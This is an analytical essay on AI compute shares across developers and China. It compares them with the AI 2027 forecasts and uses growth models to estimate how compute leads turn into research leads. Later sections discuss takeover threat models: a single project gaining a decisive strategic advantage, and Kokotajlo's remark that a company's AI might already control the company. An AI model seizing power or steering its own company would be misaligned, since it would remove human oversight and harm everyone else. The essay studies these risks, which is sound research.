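In the same ownership data, Chinese companies together had just over 5% of the world's compute, less than any one of the largest American owners. The figure covers legally imported chips and those made by Huawei. It leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI now estimates separately. It also leaves out rented compute, so chips that a Chinese company rents from an American cloud company in Malaysia count as American.

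ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count all the compute Chinese companies can use. The components of that count show how much the answer depends on what is defined as China's compute.

| What counts as China's | Running total (H100e) | Share of the 20 million sold worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Legally imported chips and Huawei's chips | 1.2 million | 6% |
| Plus chips from other Chinese makers | 1.4 million | 7% |
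| Plus smuggled chips | 1.8 million | 9% |
| Plus compute rented abroad | 2.8 million | 14% |

The last two rows are the least certain. ChinaTalk estimates that smugglers had brought about 450,000 H100e into China, while Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The higher estimate combines two approaches. One starts with the nearly 300,000 H100e reported in criminal charges and the press, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by how much each seems to sell. Using 660,000 would raise China's share in the last two rows by about one percentage point.

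Rented compute could be from 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e, and ChinaTalk puts the total at 1.8 to 4.8 million, or 9% to 24% of the world's compute. A separate estimate, based on how much compute Chinese models would need, also came to about 2.8 million. That agreement is encouraging, but both estimates required a lot of guesswork.

Counting in H100e also understates China's capacity to run models. Chinese buyers acquired about 1.5 million H20s, which are well suited to generating text but count as only about 224,000 H100e.

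*Trends in AI Supercomputers* put China's share at 15% in April 2025, far above the 5% in the ownership data. Timing is one reason for the difference. China had legally bought roughly 460,000 H100e from foreign companies, nearly all before H20 sales stopped that April. That compute would have been about 5% of the world's stock then but only 2% in December, because the world had added millions of faster chips, most of them outside China.

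The supercomputer dataset also probably misses many chips in American cloud companies' data centers because it covers only large systems, which makes China's share too large. It could include smuggled chips too, if they were in a known system. The difference in number format explains little of the gap. The supercomputer dataset measures 16-bit operations and the ownership data measures 8-bit ones, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that chips usually compare about the same in either format.

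### How *AI 2027* has done so far

Dean's forecast is comparable with these estimates only if both count the same thing. He forecasts shares of all chips produced, and on that basis OpenAI had 8.7% at the end of 2025, rather than 11–15%.

| Measure | *AI 2027* or its supplement | Estimate for the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | About 20 million sold |
| Leading company's compute, July 2025 – February 2026 | 1.6 million H100e | 1.74 million |
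| Leading company's share of chips produced | 9% | 8.7% |
| China's share, including rented compute | About 13–14% | 14% |
| China's share, without rented compute | 12% in mid-2026 | 9–10% |

The assumed and actual figures for the leader are very close. Dean predicted that the leader's share would grow by about half each year, and OpenAI's share rose by a factor of 1.5, from about 5.8% at the end of 2024 to 8.7%. Both OpenAI's compute and the world's grew faster than he had expected, and the two errors largely cancelled out. The close match is partly luck, because the error ranges are wide.

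How accurate the estimates of China's share look depends on whether rented compute counts. Dean's supplement estimates what Chinese users have access to, so the right comparison is the 14% that includes rented chips, and his forecast looks good. The story's 12% excludes rented compute, and by that measure China had only 9–10% at the end of 2025. This share may fall further, since Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* forecasts that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

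The forecast was less accurate about who owns the chips. Dean predicted that Google's share would fall from 21% at the end of 2024 to 18% at the end of 2027, but it had risen to about 25% by the end of 2025. Google's chip program was still expanding in 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter, double the quarter before. Some may be going to Anthropic, which planned to buy TPUs of its own.

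Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, judged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that compute growth was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the size of the largest training runs. Their best guess was that no company had yet done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. They put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026.

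If compute grows on schedule but AI capabilities arrive late, the leader could have more than a fifth of the world's compute by the time its AI matches Agent-4's capabilities. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculate that at 65% of the predicted pace, the events that *AI 2027* places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. A company with 8.7% of chips sold at the end of 2025 would have 21% three years later if its share grew by a third each year, and 29% if it grew by half each year.

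The evidence for 2026 is indirect. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5–6 gigawatts by the end of the year. OpenBrain uses 6 gigawatts in the 2026 part of the story, so both companies would be nearly its size. If OpenAI adds only chips as efficient as the GB200, it would finish the year with about 5.5 to 6.7 million H100e. The world would have about 52 million if its stock grew 2.6-fold, the latest annual rate in Epoch AI's data. OpenAI's share of chips sold would then be 11–13%, a little below the 14% in Dean's table for most of 2026.

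Anthropic may be close behind OpenAI, or ahead of it. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of almost $40 billion a year, while OpenAI had planned to spend about $50 billion in all of 2026. So far, the compute figures don't show the single leader that the scenario assumes.

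### How fast could the shares rise?

The leading developers have been growing faster than the industry around them. Epoch AI works through a simple case in which two companies start with 20% of the world's compute between them. Their compute quadruples each year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, while the world's triples. Their joint share is therefore multiplied by 4/3 each year:

joint share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

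The share reaches 40% after about two and a half years and a little over 80% after five, which leaves little room for the trend to continue.

A single company would take longer to become dominant but could reach 20% of operating compute fairly soon. If OpenAI started with 15% at the end of 2025 and gained share at the same rate, it would reach 20% a year later. If it started with 11%, it would reach 20% in early 2028.

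Growth rates for 2026 suggest that the calculation is reasonable but far from certain. Tripling spending more than triples compute if the price of a given amount of computing falls, as it usually has. But rental prices for AI chips had risen by about 30% by May 2026. If OpenAI's compute only tripled while the world's grew 2.6-fold, its share would rise from 11% to less than 13% in a year.

Competition also limits the share of compute any one company can gain. The five largest developers already had 38–47% of operating compute at the end of 2025. If all five grew at OpenAI's pace, they would take the rest in about three years, and after that none could gain share unless another lost it. They would have trouble taking all of it, because other users have reserved much of the world's compute in long-term contracts.

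Once the leading developers use most of the world's compute, the growth of their compute depends on how quickly the industry can make chips and build data centers. Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling their compute every year would then require investment to more than double annually, even allowing for better chips. Annual AI investment was approaching $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If it reached $1 trillion in 2027 and doubled each year, it would be $8 trillion in 2030. That much spending would be feasible only if AI had greatly accelerated economic growth.

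Money could run short sooner. According to Epoch AI, capital spending by the five largest American owners was on course in June 2026 to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They can borrow, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But borrowing only delays the shortage if revenue doesn't eventually catch up with spending.

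A company can also gain share by renting existing chips. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's data center in Memphis, and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 has about 280,000 H100e, almost a quarter of Anthropic's total compute at the end of 2025 and nearly half of xAI's. The deal moved this compute from one leading developer to another, though SpaceX still owns it.

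Building the same amount takes much longer. Epoch AI estimates that the second phase of Colossus 2, about as large as Colossus 1, came online around six months after the first. SpaceX was expanding fast enough to rent out Colossus 1 and still have about 1.1 million H100e for its own lab by mid-2026, more than the lab had used in December. It then agreed to rent Google another 110,000 chips, probably 280,000 H100e, from October.

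Deals like these quickly make annual estimates out of date. Rented compute is also less secure than owned compute, because the owner can decline to renew the contract and use the chips to compete with its former customer.

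## How much faster does a project with more compute improve?

Recent estimates suggest that a project with twice its rival's compute probably improves about 1.4 to 1.8 times as fast, if the two projects have equally good algorithms and similar numbers of staff. Over a year, that would put the rival several months behind. A lead that short wouldn't matter much in most industries, but it could be decisive if AI were compressing decades of research into a year or two.

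### A simple growth model

Economists often model AI research with a version of the growth model that Charles Jones published in 1995, in which each discovery affects how hard the next one is to make. A project has compute *C* and algorithmic efficiency *A*, which is how much capability it gets from a given amount of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) gives one simple measure of *A*, based on the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so on this measure *A* rose 700-fold.

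If AI systems do all the research, a project's research effort depends on its effective compute, *C* × *A*. More chips can run more AI researchers, and better algorithms get more work out of each chip. The growth rate of *A* is then:

growth rate of *A* = *k* × (*C* × *A*)^λ ÷ *A*^β = *k* × *C*^λ × *A*^(λ−β)

The constant *k* sets the overall speed. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much more research effort speeds up progress. Doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5. Most modelers assume λ is no higher than 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, every fourfold improvement in *A* halves the progress that a given effort produces.

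Better algorithms therefore speed up progress by adding AI researchers, but slow it down by using up the easier ideas. Suppose that λ is 0.5 and *A* has improved 16-fold. If β is 0.75, the project now improves half as fast as it did at the start. If β is 0.5, it improves at the same rate, so *A* grows exponentially. If β is 0.25, it improves twice as fast and keeps accelerating, even if it gets no more chips. This last case, where λ is greater than β, is called a software intelligence explosion.

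In the accelerating case, each doubling of *A* takes less time than the one before, and the doubling times add up to a finite total. Starting from an efficiency of *A*₀, that total is:

time to takeoff = 1 ÷ [*k* × (λ − β) × *C*^λ × *A*₀^(λ−β)]

At that moment *A* becomes infinite, which can't happen in reality. *AI 2027* gives an example in which research runs 100 times faster than normal, so the cost of training a model like GPT-4 would halve every few days, but perhaps only five to ten times before progress hit a limit. "Takeoff" here is best read as the point when a project's algorithms reach some very high level of efficiency.

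Compute appears in the formula only as *C*^λ. A project with less compute goes through the same stages of improvement, but more slowly:

rival's time = leader's time × (leader's compute ÷ rival's compute)^λ

If the leader needs 12 months and λ is 0.5, a rival with half the compute needs 12 × √2, or about 17 months, and a rival with a fifth of the compute needs 12 × √5, or about 27 months. If λ is 1, the two rivals need 24 and 60 months. The same rule gives the time to reach any level of *A* when progress is steady or slowing down, so the rival's delay doesn't depend on an explosion.

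How much the delay matters does depend on it. When the leader takes off after 12 months, the rival with half its compute is improving only 2.4 times as fast as the leader was at the start, and the rival with a fifth of its compute is still improving more slowly than the leader was then. Both rivals might improve tenfold within the year, but the leader has already made all of its improvements.

### What the calculation leaves out

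These figures apply if all the projects start with equally good algorithms, nothing leaks between them, and each project's compute stays constant. The leader's advantage would be smaller if anything leaked to the follower and larger if the leader started with better algorithms.

Constant compute is the least realistic of these assumptions. The leading developers' compute has been tripling or quadrupling every year, and a follower with new chips can do the leader's earlier work using more chips than the leader had at the time. The table below compares constant compute with compute that triples every year at both projects. The leader still takes 12 months in each case.

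| Rival's compute relative to the leader's | λ | Months if compute is constant | Months if compute triples each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.5 | 17 | 16 |
| A fifth | 0.5 | 27 | 21 |
| Half | 1 | 24 | 18 |
| A fifth | 1 | 60 | 26 |

Growth in compute hardly changes a close rival's delay, but it cuts the longest delay by more than half. The rival with a fifth of the leader's compute never closes the gap in share, but it reaches each level of compute about 18 months after the leader, because compute that triples each year grows fivefold in that time. With λ at 1, the leader could keep its 48-month advantage only if it could stop its rival from buying more chips.

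The gaps in compute between the leading companies of 2026 are much smaller than in these examples. The following times are based on Epoch AI's estimates of the compute each developer used at the end of 2025, and assume that OpenAI needs 12 months and that compute stays constant.

| Developer | Compute (H100e) | Months if λ is 0.5 | Months if λ is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 12 | 12 |
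| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 14.5 | 17.5 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 15.8 | 20.9 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 20.1 | 33.7 |

Compute alone would have put OpenAI only about three to five weeks ahead of DeepMind, a lead smaller than the uncertainty in either company's compute total. Differences in algorithms, staff and how the companies use their chips could easily have put DeepMind ahead.

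### Does progress accelerate by itself?

Researchers don't agree on whether λ is greater than β. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, has done much of the work on the question. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish an explosion in software alone, one that also involves better chip technology, and a "full-stack" explosion that also involves the industry that makes the chips. They expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one company or country and a full-stack explosion to spread it across many. A software explosion needs only the chips a project already has, so whoever starts with the most chips keeps that advantage throughout. A full-stack explosion also depends on chip factories and their suppliers, which no single AI company controls.

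Historical evidence on returns to research is thin. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) cite work by Erdil and colleagues that found returns high enough for an intelligence explosion to be possible, but with mixed results across kinds of software. Forethought's other main estimate, by Davidson and Houlden, relies mostly on how quickly the cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance has fallen. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) instead focuses on research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them.

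The difference matters because a project with a fixed number of chips can run only so many experiments. After AI has automated coding, more coding helps less and less, so further acceleration must come mainly from choosing better experiments. The forecasters ask whether AI's research taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. They measure progress by how much AI speeds up research, and check whether each doubling of that speedup takes less time than the one before.

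In the *AI 2027* takeoff forecast, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the newer model's median case, each takes 1.2 times as long as the one before if only research taste is improving. If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings take about 10 months at the older ratio and 78 months at the newer one. The forecasters aren't sure which ratio is closer to the truth. Doublings speed up in 38% of their simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as much as in *AI 2027*.

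The slower case would take less than 78 months, because the project would also be getting more chips, which the full model includes. In February 2026, Lifland's median estimate for the time from fully automated coding to superintelligence was about two years, and Kokotajlo's was about one year. Kokotajlo said in the 2025 update that he didn't expect any company to have as large a lead as OpenBrain's.

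Cunningham and colleagues try to measure whether today's AI is already improving itself fast enough for AI progress to accelerate. Their condition for acceleration also covers research that humans and AI do together, and it reduces to λ > β when AI does all the research. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For acceleration to sustain itself without more human labor or compute, each extra point on the index has to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%.

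Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents came out. At 9%, a ten-point rise would make research 2.4 times as productive, compared with about 4 times at the threshold. The estimate relies on AI engineers' reports of how much faster they work, and people are often bad at judging this. The 9% is also an average over a period when the effect was getting stronger, so Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

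### How much does half the compute slow a project down?

The exponent on compute matters even if there's no explosion. Thomas Kwa of METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, uses the same kind of growth model in his research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), but gives human labor and compute separate exponents. The two add up to between 0.8 and 1, and labor accounts for 12% to 35% of the total, so the exponent on compute is between about 0.52 and 0.88.

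A rival with half the leader's compute and the same number of human researchers would then improve at 54% to 70% of the leader's speed. Progress that took the leader 12 months would take the rival 17 to 22. The gap in Kwa's model is a little wider, because a project with more compute also automates more of its research.

Kwa calls his figures educated guesses, based on other forecasters' models and on asking around. λ = 0.5 is near the low end of the range he considers plausible, and λ = 1 is a little above the high end.

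### Can AI researchers replace experiments?

The simple model assumes that a project can turn better algorithms into faster research without limit. But research also requires compute for experiments, and a million AI researchers with no chips to test their ideas might accomplish little. Whitfill and Wu examine this possible limit by treating thinking and experimental compute as separate inputs to research. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is greater than 1, thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. If σ is less than 1, the scarcer input eventually limits the whole project.

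In their analysis, an explosion in software alone requires the following:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| σ > 1 | λ > β |
| σ = 1 | λ × thinking's weight in research > β |
| σ < 1 | β < 0, meaning that ideas get easier to find |

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition implausible because it requires ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve, in which case a fixed group of human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI's help. The middle condition is hard to meet with Kwa's figures. In his model, the exponent on labor is at most 0.35 and β is at least 0.3, so AI researchers who replaced human labor completely would produce an explosion only if the exponent were near the top of its range and β near the bottom. But Kwa designed the model to forecast automation rather than what happens afterward, and he left out superhuman research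 taste.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how companies changed their compute per employee as chips got cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. A large increase would suggest that compute can replace people. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their basic model gives σ = 2.58, which means compute and researchers substitute for each other easily.

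Their second model gives a value of about zero, meaning that the two don't substitute for each other at all. It assumes that progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best AI models. Such experiments have become more expensive as models have grown, even though each unit of compute has become cheaper. On this view, if a company's compute and the size of its models both grow tenfold, it can run no more of these experiments than before.

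We can't tell from the data which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and the second model fits the data well partly because training compute appears on both sides of its equation. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

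The AI Futures Project's median estimate is between the two results. It corresponds to a σ of about 0.87, which means compute and labor are slightly hard to substitute for each other. The forecasters chose a value below 1 partly because a value of 1 would imply that a project with unlimited compute could make unlimited progress. Kwa finds that implication less absurd than they do. He thinks a project with infinite compute could reach superintelligence within days or weeks.

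A project could also change what it works on. In the 2025 update, Lifland suggests that a company with huge numbers of AI researchers would move toward problems that need more thinking and fewer experiments. The historical data can't show this shift because no company had that much cheap labor before 2025.

### Why a bottleneck can make share matter more

A shortage of experiment compute slows every project, including the leader. But it can also make the lead longer and harder for a rival to overcome, so it doesn't necessarily make the leader's larger share of compute less dangerous.

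To see why, suppose that λ is 0.5, β is 0.2 and AI does all the research. With no bottleneck, a takeoff takes the leader 12 months and takes a rival with half the compute 17 months. Now suppose that experiments account for 30% of research effort and σ is 1. Better algorithms no longer help with that 30%, so their effect on growth falls from *A*^0.3 to *A*^0.15. Starting at the same speed as before, the leader now needs 24 months and the rival about 34, so the lead doubles from 5 months to 10.

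A rival with half the compute can still run only half the experiments and half the AI researchers, so the bottleneck doesn't change its handicap at any given level of *A*. But the bottleneck does make that handicap harder to offset with better algorithms. To match the leader's pace, the rival's algorithms would have to be about 10 times as efficient, rather than about 3 times without the bottleneck.

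The effect is stronger if the rival trains models as large as the leader's. Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and uses 75 for training and 25 for experiments. A rival with 80 units could match the training run, but it would have only 5 units left for experiments, a fifth of what the leader has. If the rival trained smaller models, it could run more experiments but would fall behind in model size.

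A shortage of human labor has the opposite effect. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) proves that a project's research capacity has a ceiling as long as some research tasks still need people, no matter how much compute the project has. With *L* human researchers and a fraction α of tasks that AI can do, the ceiling is:

maximum research capacity = *L* ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

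Here σ measures how easily one research task can replace another, and it has to be less than 1. If a company has 1,000 researchers, AI can do 90% of the tasks and σ is 0.5, the company can never do more research than 100,000 people could without AI. A rival with the same staff and equally capable AI has the same ceiling, even if it has a tenth of the compute. At 99% automation the ceiling rises to 10 million people, and the difference in compute is much more likely to separate the two companies.

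Compute share therefore probably matters more in the later stages of automation than it does now. Data could be another limit. A project that has run out of useful training data can't fix that with more chips unless it can use them to generate its own data.

### *AI 2027* against the model

In August 2027, the Chinese project DeepCent has about half of OpenBrain's compute and is progressing at half its pace. This would suggest λ = 1 if compute were the only difference, but DeepCent also has worse AI. Compared with human researchers working alone, AI makes algorithmic research 10 times as fast at DeepCent and 25 times as fast at OpenBrain. If the two companies' human researchers would have been equally fast without AI, DeepCent's algorithms would be improving at 40% of OpenBrain's pace.

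If half the compute were the only reason DeepCent moved at 40% of OpenBrain's pace, λ would have to be about 1.3, which is higher than most modelers allow. At λ = 0.5, half the compute would give DeepCent 71% of OpenBrain's pace. Its weaker algorithms would have to explain the rest of the gap, though those could result from DeepCent having had less compute in earlier months.

The story's timeline gives a better test. China steals OpenBrain's Agent-2 model in February, which leaves the two projects with roughly equal models. Six months later, DeepCent is two months behind, so it has taken six months to make the progress OpenBrain made in four. That implies a λ of about 0.58 if DeepCent had half of OpenBrain's compute throughout.

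The accelerating model then gives a date range for OpenBrain's takeoff. With λ at 0.58, DeepCent would be down to half of OpenBrain's pace after six months if OpenBrain's whole takeoff took 12 months, and down to 40% if it took nine. The model therefore puts takeoff between November 2027 and February 2028, a range that includes December 2027, when superintelligence arrives in *AI 2027*. The scenario's pace, two-month gap and date of superintelligence are surprisingly consistent with each other.

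This tests only whether the story is consistent, not whether it is likely. The result also depends heavily on the compute shares. From March to August, Dean's supplement gives OpenBrain 16% of the world's compute, and China has about 12%. With those figures, λ would have to be about 1.4 to put DeepCent two months behind. Spies were also passing some of OpenBrain's secrets to DeepCent for most of this period. Without those secrets, the gap would presumably have been wider and the implied λ higher.

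*AI 2027* also assumes a severe bottleneck. In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of its best programmer, each working 30 times faster than a human, but this workforce makes its algorithms improve only 4 times faster. By June, its algorithms are improving 10 times faster, but overall AI progress is only about 5 times faster because roughly half of normal progress comes from adding compute, which AI hasn't accelerated.

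The model doesn't explain OpenBrain's lead over other American companies as well. Progress that took OpenBrain a year would take its closest rival in Dean's forecast, which has four fifths as much compute, 13.4 months with λ at 0.5 and 15 months with λ at 1. The difference in compute would account for only about six weeks to three months of the roughly six-month gap.

### How long does the lead have to be?

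In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the length of a takeoff with the gap between projects. If a takeoff lasts days or weeks and the nearest rival is months behind, the leader finishes before the rival starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it together. A takeoff of months or a few years could go either way. He thought that reaching strong superintelligence a few months early could be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. Because he expected progress to accelerate, he thought the leader might gain this advantage even if the takeoff wasn't especially fast.

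In the growth model, when projects start level, the gap that compute creates is a fixed proportion of the takeoff's length. If λ is 0.5, a rival with half the leader's compute takes 41% longer, whether the leader needs a month or a decade. But a head start doesn't shrink when the takeoff is short. In the next table, the leader has a three-month head start and twice its rival's compute, and λ is 0.5.

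| Leader's takeoff | Gap from compute | Gap from head start | Total gap | Total gap as a share of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.8 months | 3 months | 3.8 months | 190% |
| 12 months | 5 months | 3 months | 8 months | 66% |
| 36 months | 15 months | 3 months | 18 months | 50% |

In a very fast takeoff, the head start decides who wins, and having twice the compute adds less than a month to the lead. In a slow takeoff, most of the lead comes from compute, but rivals and governments have much longer to respond. Compute share is therefore likely to matter most in takeoffs that last from several months to a few years, the range Lifland and Kokotajlo expect.

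*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) is the best-known attempt to say how long a lead has to be in a slower takeoff. Kokotajlo was responding to people who expected AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster, with many countries and companies advancing together. He accepted that description but still thought there was at least a 30% chance that one project would be able to take over the world.

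He argued from military history that, several times since the Industrial Revolution, the most powerful country could have defeated the whole world of 30 years earlier. Iron steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade, and he thought the Germany of 1939 would have been a strong favorite against the entire world of 1910. If progress were 10 times faster, a 3-year lead would be worth as much as those 30 years, and if it were 100 times faster, 0.3 years would be enough. Leads of that length already happen in technology, and a company could keep one by hiding its discoveries while still using everyone else's published work.

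Combining his range with the growth model gives a rough idea of how much compute the leader needs. The figures below assume that the takeoff lasts 12 months, the projects start level and their compute stays constant. To get a lead of 0.3 years, the leader needs about 1.7 times its rival's compute if λ is 0.5, or 1.3 times if λ is 1. To get a lead of three years, it needs 16 times or 4 times as much, respectively. The share of the world's compute this requires depends on the rival's share. A company with 20% would have about 1.7 times the compute of a rival with 12%, but only 1.25 times that of a rival with 16%.

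The historical part of the argument is weaker. No country has ever fought the world of 30 years earlier, and the leading powers were only a few years apart and kept one another in check. A modern army might easily defeat an older one but still be unable to occupy every country. Also, none of the defenders in Kokotajlo's historical examples had nuclear weapons.

Kokotajlo later found a different mistake, which he described in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose one company has made discoveries that would take its rival three years to match. If both companies start innovating ten times faster, the rival can match those discoveries in about four months, so the leader has to accumulate ten times as many secret discoveries to stay three years ahead.

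He compares the two projects to identical cars accelerating onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The comparison holds if each project makes all its own discoveries. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the effect is more like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the time between them shrinks. The growth model above assumes that every idea stays private, so it overstates the lead that extra compute would give a company in an industry where most discoveries are published or leaked.

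A decisive lead is still possible after this correction, because a project needs a shorter lead when progress is faster. In the discussion under the review, one reader suggested that power depends on the lead in ideas rather than in time, and Kokotajlo replied that this might well be a better way to model it. Another reader pointed out that spying and leaks depend on people and institutions, which may not speed up as much as AI research does. If they don't, a company could build up secret discoveries faster than others could steal them.

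Secrecy, however, makes it harder to pay for compute. A company that keeps its best models to itself gives up revenue, while a competitor that sells similar models can spend its revenue on chips. In the growth model, the secretive company's *C* would fall relative to its rival's while it tried to increase its lead in *A*. It could avoid this for a few years if investors or a government funded it, or if it sold access to weaker models.

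Christiano, whose forecast Kokotajlo was answering, accepted that a major world power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to fight a government if it could gain control of that government, for example through lobbying, and that the company's AI might already control the company.

He also kept one estimate that is close to a threshold. He thought that doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give a single company a decisive strategic advantage. He didn't derive the 30% from a model, and it's a share of research progress, which may be quite different from a share of compute. For example, a company with 30% of the world's chips that used most of them to serve customers would do much less than 30% of the research.

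## Does training, experiment or inference compute matter more for pulling ahead?

While people still direct most AI research, compute for experiments and training probably helps a project pull ahead the most. Once AI systems do the research themselves, inference compute becomes more important, because it determines how many copies of its best AI a project can run and how fast they think. A project's total compute is still a better guide to its prospects than how it currently divides that compute, since it can move many of its chips between uses within days.

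### What an extra chip buys

More training compute produces a stronger model, or the same model sooner. A project only has to train a model once, however many copies it runs. Epoch AI points out that a company that instantly learned how to reproduce a rival's innovations would still need a new training run of perhaps three months, during which the rival would keep advancing.

Developers use experiment compute to find out which ideas work. A company at the frontier has nobody to imitate, so it should need more experiments than a follower does, but Denain and Wu found only mixed support for that. Final training runs took 12.3% of spending on research and development (R&D) compute at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers, against about 10% at OpenAI. MiniMax looks like a follower that skips some experiments, but its figure could be as low as 12% without its video models,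 and Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's. Even followers seem to use most of their R&D compute for work other than final training runs.

When a developer runs models for its own staff, inference compute provides AI labor. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organization was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every workday of human labor. Before June, the agents ran for less total time than people worked. The median researcher was using over $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users were using more than $7,000. An extra agent is worth less if nobody has time to direct it, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

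Agents also create demand for experiments. Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August. The company's compute had grown too, so agents may account for only part of the increase. OpenAI thinks compute may hold research back more as other bottlenecks ease.

Inference for customers brings in revenue. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.95 billion in the third quarter, mostly from customers' use of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. That exceeded its compute bill of nearly $10 billion, so revenue from inference helped pay for the chips used in research.

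### How developers divide their compute now

A growing share of OpenAI's compute has gone to serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that R&D took almost three quarters of the company's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. Anthropic's R&D share in 2025 was between those two figures.

| Developer and year | Research and training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion (74%) | $1.8 billion (26%) |
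| OpenAI, 2025 | About $8 billion (50%) | About $8 billion (50%) |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion (60%) | $2.7 billion (40%) |

The 2024 figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors that September, so they include a projection for the last quarter. OpenAI had spread the cost of its research compute over "multiple years", which Epoch AI assumed meant two. The 2025 amounts for OpenAI come from applying the even split to its reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion. Epoch AI cites the $4.1 billion as Anthropic's spending on training, and the rest of Anthropic's $6.8 billion cloud bill presumably went on inference.

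Even with these uncertainties, OpenAI's inference spending grew much faster than its R&D spending, rising about 4.5-fold in a year while R&D spending rose about 60%. Someone who looked only at OpenAI's total compute would have overestimated how quickly its research was expanding.

The split can therefore offset a large difference in compute share. If a project has 20% of the world's compute and gives half of it to customers, it has 10% of the world's compute left for research and training. A project with 12% that gives only 13% of its chips to customers has slightly more left, about 10.4%.

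The second project would need another source of money. If customers still use 40% of Anthropic's compute, cutting their share to 13% would take away about two thirds of the chips serving them. If revenue shrank in proportion, it would fall to around $5.5 billion a quarter, a little over half of what the company spends on compute. Raising prices would reduce the loss, and investors might cover the rest for a year or so if they expected the research to pay off.

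Dollar figures also overstate how many arithmetic operations go to research. Denain and Wu note that experiments usually keep chips less busy than final training runs do, because jobs fail and researchers stop to fix bugs. Two companies with the same R&D budget could get quite different amounts of useful work from it.

### The split in *AI 2027*

Dean expects the leading company to move its compute away from customers and large training runs as AI takes over its research. He calls this part of his forecast a best guess.

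| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Last quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Synthetic data (training material that models generate) | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 4% |

The company's total compute grows 60-fold between 2024 and the end of 2027, so even the uses that lose share get far more compute. Compute for customers grows about 24-fold, training about 30-fold, and experiments more than 500-fold. Training loses share partly because the company finishes its last very large pretraining run in 2026. After that it keeps improving the same model, and 95% of its training compute goes to reinforcement learning and other post-training.

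Dean's starting point for 2024 probably gives experiments too little compute. It gives training runs ten times as much as experiments, but only a small share of OpenAI's R&D spending went to final training runs. Part of the difference arises because Dean counts work toward unreleased models as training. He also expected customers to use 30% of compute in 2025, but OpenAI's customers used about half.

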